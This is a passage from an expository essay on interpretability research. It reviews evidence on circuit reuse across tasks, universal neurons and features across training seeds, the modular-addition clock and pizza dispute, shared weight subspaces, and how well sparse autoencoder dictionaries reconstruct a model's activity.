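The two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. Explaining each circuit separately would take 57 entries, one for each head in each circuit, whereas a shared library would need 32.

GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, though it always names one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

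The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the higher accuracy is not very surprising in itself. The head that lowers logits acts on the answer directly, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test, because they work mainly through the mover heads. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. A connection found in one task therefore predicted the effect of an intervention in another, which is good evidence for a reusable function.

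It is less clear how common such functions are. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they expected it to need a similar process to the name task. Two other tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, shared only 17 to 25% of their components with the name and colour circuits. The overlap between the name and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least five of GPT-2 XL's ten name-task heads behaved the same way in both tasks, so the larger model seems to have several heads of each kind and to rely on different ones for each task.

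### Components that recur and neurons that are specific

Two circuits could also overlap heavily because both contain parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

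They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by taking the 10% of components with the highest scores. A component was an attention head or a whole MLP block. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then calculated two quantities:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

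They repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons in place of components, and with a second attribution method, RelP, which calculates the gradients differently.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

In the component circuits, mostly the same components matter from one example of a task to the next. For most tasks, removing these components does more damage than removing a random set of the same size and mix. But when circuits are found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. In the neuron circuits, few neurons recur across examples, but removing a task's own neurons does far more damage than removing another task's.

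The high reuse of components is less impressive given how much of the model each circuit contains. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit has 24 components. With EAP-IG, over 90% of the components in the model's task circuits are MLP blocks, so each circuit includes most of the 26. Those 26 blocks hold about 1.7 billion of the model's 2.6 billion parameters. A circuit with a tenth of the components can therefore contain more than half of the weights, and removing it would hurt performance on almost any task.

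Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, using only components that appeared in every example, and removed those that belonged to only one of the two tasks. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25% on average. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

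The low reuse of neurons partly reflects the cutoff, because a neuron that matters in 40% of a task's examples doesn't count. But the name task shows that examples of the same task can really depend on different parts of the model. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples of the name task left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. A description of only the recurring features would therefore omit the ones that select the name.

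### Between whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani's results show a trade-off between coarse and fine parts. A library of MLP blocks has only a few entries, and every task uses the same ones, but each block contains thousands of neurons and would need a long explanation. Single neurons are more informative about a task, but a description would need a new list of them for nearly every example. The digit dictionaries had a similar trade-off, and pen strokes were the best compromise.

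In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits, even though features seem a natural candidate for a language model's equivalent of pen strokes. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, however, with an average task needing 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Features were also reused much more on addition, at 41% compared with 4% for neurons. These results come from one model, and other feature dictionaries might do better.

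Researchers can also count the connections between components. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Calculating with digits and calculating with number words used similar circuits, but spelling out an expression in words used a different circuit from working out its value. Circuits for arithmetic were of little use for grammar, and vice versa. Finding the first operation in a sum and finding a particular word in a sentence's structure both require parsing, but even these tasks did not share a usable circuit.

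At this level, models seem to reuse circuits when the same ability is needed in different wording, but they don't use the same circuits for every ability. This is closer to a library of functions than the component results suggest, but a description of a model would still need separate entries for arithmetic and grammar, and perhaps for many other abilities.

### Different circuits for the same computation

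The method used to find a circuit can affect which components it contains more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The broad contrast between components and neurons holds under both methods, but which components appear to perform a task depends heavily on the method researchers use to find them.

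Changing the examples can also change the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the strongest connections for variants of a single task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-12B, any two of several rating tasks share about half or more of their components, but the strongest connections vary between samples of the data.

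Such differences don't necessarily mean that the model computes the answer differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should then produce the sixth word, as an induction head would. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits, using three sets of examples for each condition and five Pythia models.

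ACDC, the method used to find the circuits, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, but only 0.37 in the largest, Pythia-1.4b. This lower overlap is weak evidence that larger models handle rare and common words separately, because two circuits from the same band in Pythia-1.4b, extracted from different examples, overlapped barely more, at 0.39.

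Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the connections found in only one band to the core shared by all five conditions. The added connections helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as they helped that band. They interpret the many circuits as alternative samples of one copying mechanism. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found circuits that differed but worked across bands.

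The shared core alone keeps 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 13.7% in Pythia-1.4b. This drop does not show that larger models share less of the computation, because the core includes only connections that appear in all five conditions. In the four larger models, connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 possible connections, compared with 1,324 in Pythia-70m, so it probably has many more routes for the same information. If either of two routes is enough, a search that removes connections one at a time will drop one and keep the other, and a small change in the examples can affect which one it keeps.

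To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to answer in two different ways, by copying from the prompt or by recalling memorised pairs. The circuits for the two methods had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one did not help the other.

The main comparisons all vary the words within a task, so they do not show how much different tasks share. They do show that low overlap is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, just as Li and Subramani's results show that high overlap is weak evidence for a shared function. Explaining the copying requires describing only one of the equivalent circuits, but a description of the trained weights has to include all of them.

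Counting components instead of connections also makes a circuit look more complete than it is. The core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b rose by 85 percentage points when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from its components. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium is based on a count of heads, so it may overstate how many connections the two tasks share, but the repair experiment does not depend on that count.

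### General equipment or reusable functions

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks recur across tasks because they do general work, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks, and three are attention heads. One head puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which explains little about any task. Another attends to the digits in addition and to the names in the name task. This head could be a reusable function for finding the relevant tokens, but the evidence consists of attention patterns on 16 prompts per task.

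Much of the apparent conflict with Merullo and colleagues arises because the two studies count different things as components. Their circuits for the name and colour tasks contain only attention heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits could not add to the overlap. The low overlap with the other two tasks also makes it unlikely that the 25 shared heads are parts that every task needs.

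Another possible reason for the overlap is superposition, which also occurs in InceptionV1's neurons. Addition and science questions could use different features of the same MLP block, in which case the overlap would overstate how much computation they share. Comparing smaller parts should reduce this problem without removing it, and neuron circuits are more task-specific.

A shared head can also behave differently from one task to the next. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small network were linked, then changed only the question. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they kept the written question the same and edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact. The same later heads then responded to different facts and affected later components differently. A library entry that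 gave each head one fixed effect would therefore be wrong for some tasks. But a single entry might work if it took the task as an argument, as in "read whichever fact the question asks for". Mohapatra and Bassett did not test whether such a rule could replace the heads.

Some shared heads appear to perform the same function when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompt for the same tasks and found that, on average, 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same in both. These heads produced the same outputs in both styles. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. This suggests a library in which each function serves a group of related tasks, so the library's length would depend on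 how many such groups a model has. None of these experiments measures that number, and none of Li and Subramani's six tasks requires a long answer or working through several steps.

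## Whether separately trained networks learn the same parts

A network can use one head for several tasks, and two separately trained networks can develop similar heads. Parts shared between networks barely shorten the description of any one network, but they raise the question of whether a description in terms of repeated parts reflects the trained network or only the training setup that produced it.

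How often parts recur depends on what counts as the same part. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes networks that produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or contain components with the same specialised function. The evidence also varies in strictness, from neurons that are active on the same inputs, through shared features and circuits, to matching weights. Two networks that compute exactly the same thing can still fail the weight test, because their neurons may be in a different order.

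### Neurons that respond to the same text

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Small with each other, and did the same with five copies of GPT-2 Medium. The copies of each model differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program generates a network's starting weights. The researchers kept the architecture and data the same to make agreement as likely as possible, so their results give a rough upper limit on agreement between networks that differ more.

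For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activation correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. A search through tens of thousands of neurons will turn up some high correlations by chance. They therefore repeated it with random mixtures of a layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves, and calculated

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

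They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 Medium passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The universal neurons are unusually easy to describe. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a token's position, to a comma just before the current token, or to a topic such as medicine. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

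Some broad patterns recur even though most individual neurons have no match. From about halfway through GPT-2 Medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this order in all five copies, and largely the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

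Universal neurons often have near duplicates in their own network. One network had 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text. A template would probably save less here than for the rotated curve detectors, because very few neurons had nearly the same weights as another, so the template would need many corrections. The apparent duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

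*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. These shares are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a neuron here needed a match in only one other copy, not on average across four. They also depend heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% passed one of 0.6.

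When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. They also report that setting all the other neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. If so, GPT-2 Small barely uses about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe because the MLP blocks hold two thirds of the weights in its layers. The result would be more plausible if the control group were the same size as the universal group, but the paper describes the control as all non-universal neurons. If the result holds, a small set of recurring parts would have very high coverage.

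### Features and the method that finds them

Neurons may match so rarely because they are the wrong parts to compare. Two networks could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Researchers can search for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but an SAE also starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same network may learn different features.

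In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated this effect by training two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each feature in an SAE has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the layer's activity. They paired the features one to one and measured the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if both its vectors scored at least 0.7 with the same partner.

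By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE probably misses many features that people could understand.

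None of this disagreement can come from differences between models, because there was only one model. Its size also varies widely with the set-up. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a match of less than 4%.

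| Source | Model | Features in the dictionary | Requirement for a match | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | writing vectors at least 0.7 similar | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | both vectors at least 0.7 similar, paired one to one | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | as above | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | several, including Gemma 3 | 8 per dimension of the layer | each feature the other's nearest match, at least 0.7 similar | 1.1–3.9% |

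Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and that it depends on the type of SAE. These factors may explain part of the range in the table, but no study has tested all of them together.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for much of the disagreement. A plane has no unique pair of axes, so two SAEs can describe the same plane with different ones. The unstable features, those that failed to reappear in other runs, lay mostly in a region of the activity space that did reappear. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Many of the unstable features respond to fragments of words, while stable ones more often correspond to phrases or grammatical roles.

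Gerasimov and colleagues then built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the layer's activity nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary that depends less on one random initialization can therefore describe the layer almost as accurately.

Many of the stable features may be the model's own neurons rather than new discoveries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input. In a dictionary of a million features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 recurred across seeds. In most set-ups, more than half of the recurring features were neurons. Neurons may be the parts of a model that dictionaries recover most reliably, even though they rarely match between separately trained models.

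Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from two models if the features were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the directions along which the two arrangements line up best and averages the correlations. It gave 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero.

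These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This left 10 to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons, and 7% in one comparison of two Llama models. The selection favours agreement, so the results show that some regions of the two models are alike but not how much of each model those regions cover.

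*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, which avoided the need for matching. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. Its labels also carried over, so researchers can describe a feature once for all four models. Each model still needs its own encoder and decoder to specify how it represents every entry. A description by repeated parts could therefore share the labels across models, but not the instructions for each use.

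SharedSAE is trained to make each model's features reconstruct the other models' activity, so it shows that a common dictionary is possible, but not that the models would develop one on their own. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard joint dictionary classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. Some of these features may still be shared, because separately trained models could represent the same feature in different directions. For example, McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that an SAE from one small Pythia model failed on another until a rotation aligned the two models' activity.

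Much of the apparent conflict between Paulo and Belrose's results and those of Lan and colleagues therefore comes from the method. A low match between two dictionaries is weak evidence that two models differ, since dictionaries trained on the same model can also match poorly. But the studies that find agreement either select the features that match or train for agreement. They are better evidence for shared regions and relations between features than for a shared list of features. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly concludes that the evidence is stronger for shared algorithms than for shared representations.

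### A dispute about modular addition

The clearest test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm uses modular addition, a task small enough to analyse completely. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock.

Trained networks place the numbers around circles. For a whole number f, called the frequency, a and b correspond to the angles

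α = 2πfa/n and β = 2πfb/n

Adding the numbers then amounts to adding the angles, and full turns cancel out, as the task requires. One way to add them uses the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching identity for the sine. A network can then score each possible answer c by cos(α + β − 2πfc/n), which is largest when c is correct. With n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer beats its neighbours by less than 0.006, so networks combine several frequencies to widen the gap.

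This method became known as the clock. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the analysis to other groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition. They found mixed evidence for universality. The networks used circuits from one family, but which of those circuits a network learned varied between runs.

Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas then seemed to find a counterexample, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They changed the attention layer so that it weighted both inputs equally instead of learning its weights. They concluded that the altered networks used another method, the pizza, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors:

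(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The vector sum points along the line halfway between the two angles, and doubling its angle gives α + β. Computing it requires only addition, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication. But the sum shrinks as the two points move apart on the circle, so the network gets a weaker signal from some pairs of numbers than from others. If one small change to the architecture produces an unrelated circuit, even networks that learn the same simple task don't necessarily use the same algorithm.

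Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reply that both kinds of network learn the pizza. Their argument starts from an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the activation function, is approximately

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, expanding the cosines shows that every neuron with the same frequency depends on only two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These are the coordinates of the pizza. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons depend on cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neurons of this form cannot produce the clock.

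Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the argument on two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each supposed type. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation among neurons that shared a frequency, as expected of the pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons' phases had nearly the same distribution whether attention was learned or fixed. Networks designed to pass on the two numbers' representations side by side, instead of adding them, learned the torus. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the pizza, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all the networks use one class of shapes and that universality may hold after all.

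The evidence that the supposed clock networks are not clocks is strong, but whether the broader conclusion holds depends on how loosely one defines "the same". The torus and the pizza are different representations, and a network's architecture determines which one it learns. The frequencies also differ between networks, so a description of any one network must list its frequencies.

With that list, the network can be described briefly. In the simplest design, the network adds two lists of 128 numbers and passes the result to 1,024 neurons, which have 131,072 incoming weights. If the formula fitted exactly, a frequency, a phase and a scale for each neuron would specify how it responds to every pair of inputs. The description would then need 3,072 numbers, about 98% fewer than the weights, plus a short description of the circles. The fit is approximate, so an accurate description would also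 need corrections. Modular addition is also a simple task, whose whole rule fits in a sentence.

### Common directions in the weights

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, compared weights directly, in more than 1,200 models. They propose that networks with the same architecture keep most of their learned information in a small set of common directions, whatever their task or starting weights. For each layer, they subtract the average weights of a collection of models and find the directions along which the models vary most. In simplified form, they approximate the weights of model m as

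Wₘ ≈ μ + U Cₘ

where μ is the average, U contains the common directions and Cₘ contains the model's own coefficients.

One collection Kaushik and colleagues studied had about 500 vision transformers, which process images. They rebuilt five further models from 16 directions per layer, leaving out the first and last layers, and average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. They also studied 500 LoRAs, small sets of weight changes that adapt a base model to a task. Most of the variation among the LoRAs lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer, and models rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

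All 500 LoRAs modify Mistral-7B, and the 50 Llama models in another collection are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Within each collection, the models resemble each other partly because they started from the same trained weights. The vision transformers came from a public website without any selection, so many of them may also share starting weights.

Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers provide a fairer test, because each was trained from scratch on a different dataset. When such models were rebuilt from directions common to their weights, their accuracy averaged 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. This is evidence that the weights share structure, but it comes from only nine networks. In a separate test on five ResNet-50s, some of them fine-tuned, rebuilding reduced accuracy at recognising pet breeds from 93.5% to 83.8%, so the common directions can leave out information that a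 particular task needs.

Kaushik and colleagues state that their theory "does not prove universality". It describes when researchers could accurately estimate a common set of directions from a limited number of models, but it doesn't imply that a small common set exists. Applying the theory to actual weights also assumes that all the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough to them for a linear approximation to hold. The ResNets trained from scratch do not meet this condition.

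Kaushik and colleagues report that the 500 vision transformers take up 100 times less memory in the new form. That is still as much as five ordinary models, so someone with only one model would save nothing. Once the library exists, adapting it to a new task takes about 10,000 coefficients, compared with 86 million weights for full training, but on one set of flower photographs this reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 90.1%. The directions also have no known meaning, so they make the description shorter but no easier to understand.

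### Recurrence as evidence for the recipe claim

Nearly all of these results are consistent with the recipe claim, because networks with the same recipe and similar data should develop similar parts. Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* treats the brain's circuit motifs as part of its recipe. It recommends that neuroscientists study motifs because these "likely are genetically specified", while the exact connections between individual neurons are probably learned. By analogy, induction heads and curve detectors would belong with the recipe, and the incompressible part would be whatever differs from one network to the next.

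The analogy is weaker for artificial networks, because the code that builds and trains a language model doesn't specify an induction head the way genes might specify a motif in the brain. The head forms during training, from random weights and a lot of text, and researchers discovered it by examining trained networks.

Explaining why a part forms is also different from stating what it computes. In the dispute over modular addition, both sides knew the architecture, the learning rule, the objective and every possible training example. They still disagreed about whether the networks multiplied or added, and they could settle the question only by studying trained networks. The formula for the neurons' inputs describes what those networks compute, and it would remain true even if someone later derived it from the architecture and training setup.

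The data complicate the defence further, because the recipe doesn't include them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data. If so, parts that recur under many recipes are things the networks learned about the world, and they aren't evidence for any one recipe. Lillicrap and Kording expect such knowledge to resist compression. Curve detectors and the universal neurons for letters are small counterexamples, since people can describe them briefly.

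Researchers can separate the effects of recipe and data by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 image networks in this way. They extracted 50 dimensions from each network's similarity values for 22,248 photographs, and some of these dimensions grouped images of animals or food. They scored each dimension by how closely it matched its counterparts in the other networks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54, and untrained networks scored close to zero.

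Among 64 networks trained to classify the same photographs, the type of architecture made no significant difference to the scores. Among networks that shared an architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Of four networks that differed only in their training data, one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Seven networks trained on different large collections of web images had very similar scores.

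Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, objective or data accounts for the common dimensions, and suggest that these dimensions reflect the visual world. But some of their comparisons are too small to rule out an influence of these choices. In one comparison of three objectives across only nine networks, the objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation in scores, but this was not statistically significant. All the trained networks also learned from photographs or similar images, so the study doesn't show what they would share without such images. The spatial filters that form even under random labels also suggest that the images influence what networks learn.

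Prediction would be a more direct test of the two views. If someone could predict from the recipe and a brief summary of the data which parts would form, where, and how they would differ between seeds, the recipe would explain the parts and a separate list of them would be redundant. Nobody can do this for a large network. Even in small networks, different seeds can produce differences that are not obvious from the recipe. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four copies of a small language model whose large-scale organisation was very similar, although one structure developed differently in two of them for reasons the researchers did not identify.

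Another test would be to ablate parts of networks that differ only in their seeds and see whether a specific account of each network predicted the effects better than a general account of what such networks contain. If the general account did as well, a defender of the recipe claim could fairly say that we learn nothing about the individual network from its parts. If the specific account did better and stayed short, it would be a short description of a trained network, as the fourth premise of the argument from repeated parts requires. If it did better only when it was nearly as long as the list of weights, Lillicrap and Kording would be right about incompressibility.

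The image networks partly indicate how much a general account would miss. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and found that dimensions specific to one network contributed about as much to its similarity judgements as common ones did. People could interpret nearly all of the most universal dimensions but found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. The removal experiment measured similarity judgements, not accuracy, so the network-specific dimensions may matter less for classifying photographs.

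## Dictionaries of features as descriptions of a model

Curve detectors, named attention heads and universal neurons each account for a small share of a network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could cover much more, because researchers train an SAE to reproduce all of a layer's activity from one dictionary of features. But the dictionary describes the network's activity, not the weights that produce it. Some later methods use features to build a substitute for part of the model, and others split the weights themselves into simple pieces.

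### More features than neurons

A layer of 768 neurons can have at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A language model seems to need many more features than that to represent all the names, topics and turns of phrase it can recognise. The usual explanation for how they fit is superposition, in which the features' directions are only roughly perpendicular. InceptionV1, for example, spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

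Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Suppose the features have the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading of a feature's strength is the sum of the two neurons' activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their real strength. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of neurons, so a real layer could hold far more features than neurons.

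### Rebuilding activity from a dictionary

An SAE searches for these directions without anyone telling it what they mean. In the standard version described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns a layer's activity x into a strength for each dictionary entry, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

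x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, and each has as many numbers as the layer has dimensions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

For example, a layer with four neurons might have activity x = (1.3, 2.2, 0.4, 0.8) on one token and a dictionary of eight entries. If b is zero and the encoder gives five entries a strength of zero, the decoder adds up the other three.

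| Entry | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| 7 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | (1.2, 2.2, 0.5, 0.8) |

The sum misses two of the four numbers by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty on the strengths is 0.035 and the loss is 0.055. Someone who has the dictionary can describe the layer's activity with three entry numbers and three strengths, plus corrections if they need the exact values.

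The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the entries that remain active. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token. Another problem is that some entries stop activating entirely during training. Without countermeasures, these made up as much as 90% of some dictionaries, but Gao and colleagues kept them to 7% of their largest one.

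### How much a dictionary reproduces

Gao and colleagues built a dictionary with 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, they avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activity to zero. But the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, which shows that setting the activity to zero is a lenient baseline.

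Larger dictionaries help slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of variance that their GPT-4 dictionaries failed to explain, with n entries of which k are active at once:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11%. The second term is about 0.20 regardless of n. A dictionary with 16 million entries would therefore leave about 30% of the variance unexplained, and an infinitely large one would still leave 20%. Allowing 128 active entries lowers these figures to 23% and 18%. The formula is a fit to smaller experiments and applies only when k is small. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, and suggest that some of the activity may be noise or have a structure that a sparse sum can't capture.

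Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction error left by dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found that it is far from random. A linear function of the layer's original activity could predict 15 to 72% of the variation in the error itself and 70 to 95% of the variation in its size. Small and larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

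As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the rest stayed about the same size for a fixed number of active entries. New SAEs reconstructed this remainder less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret. Relative to its size, the remainder raised the model's loss about as much as the predictable part did, so it isn't harmless noise that can be left out of a description of the model.

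Correcting a description with the predictable part of the error is of little use, because the prediction requires the layer's original activity, and someone who had that would not need the reconstruction. The finding helps more with the search for better dictionaries, because it suggests that SAEs are missing whole groups of directions that contribute to most tokens.

### Whether a dictionary is short

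The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers wide. An SAE with 16,384 entries, a modest size, needs an encoder and a decoder with 2,304 numbers per entry each:

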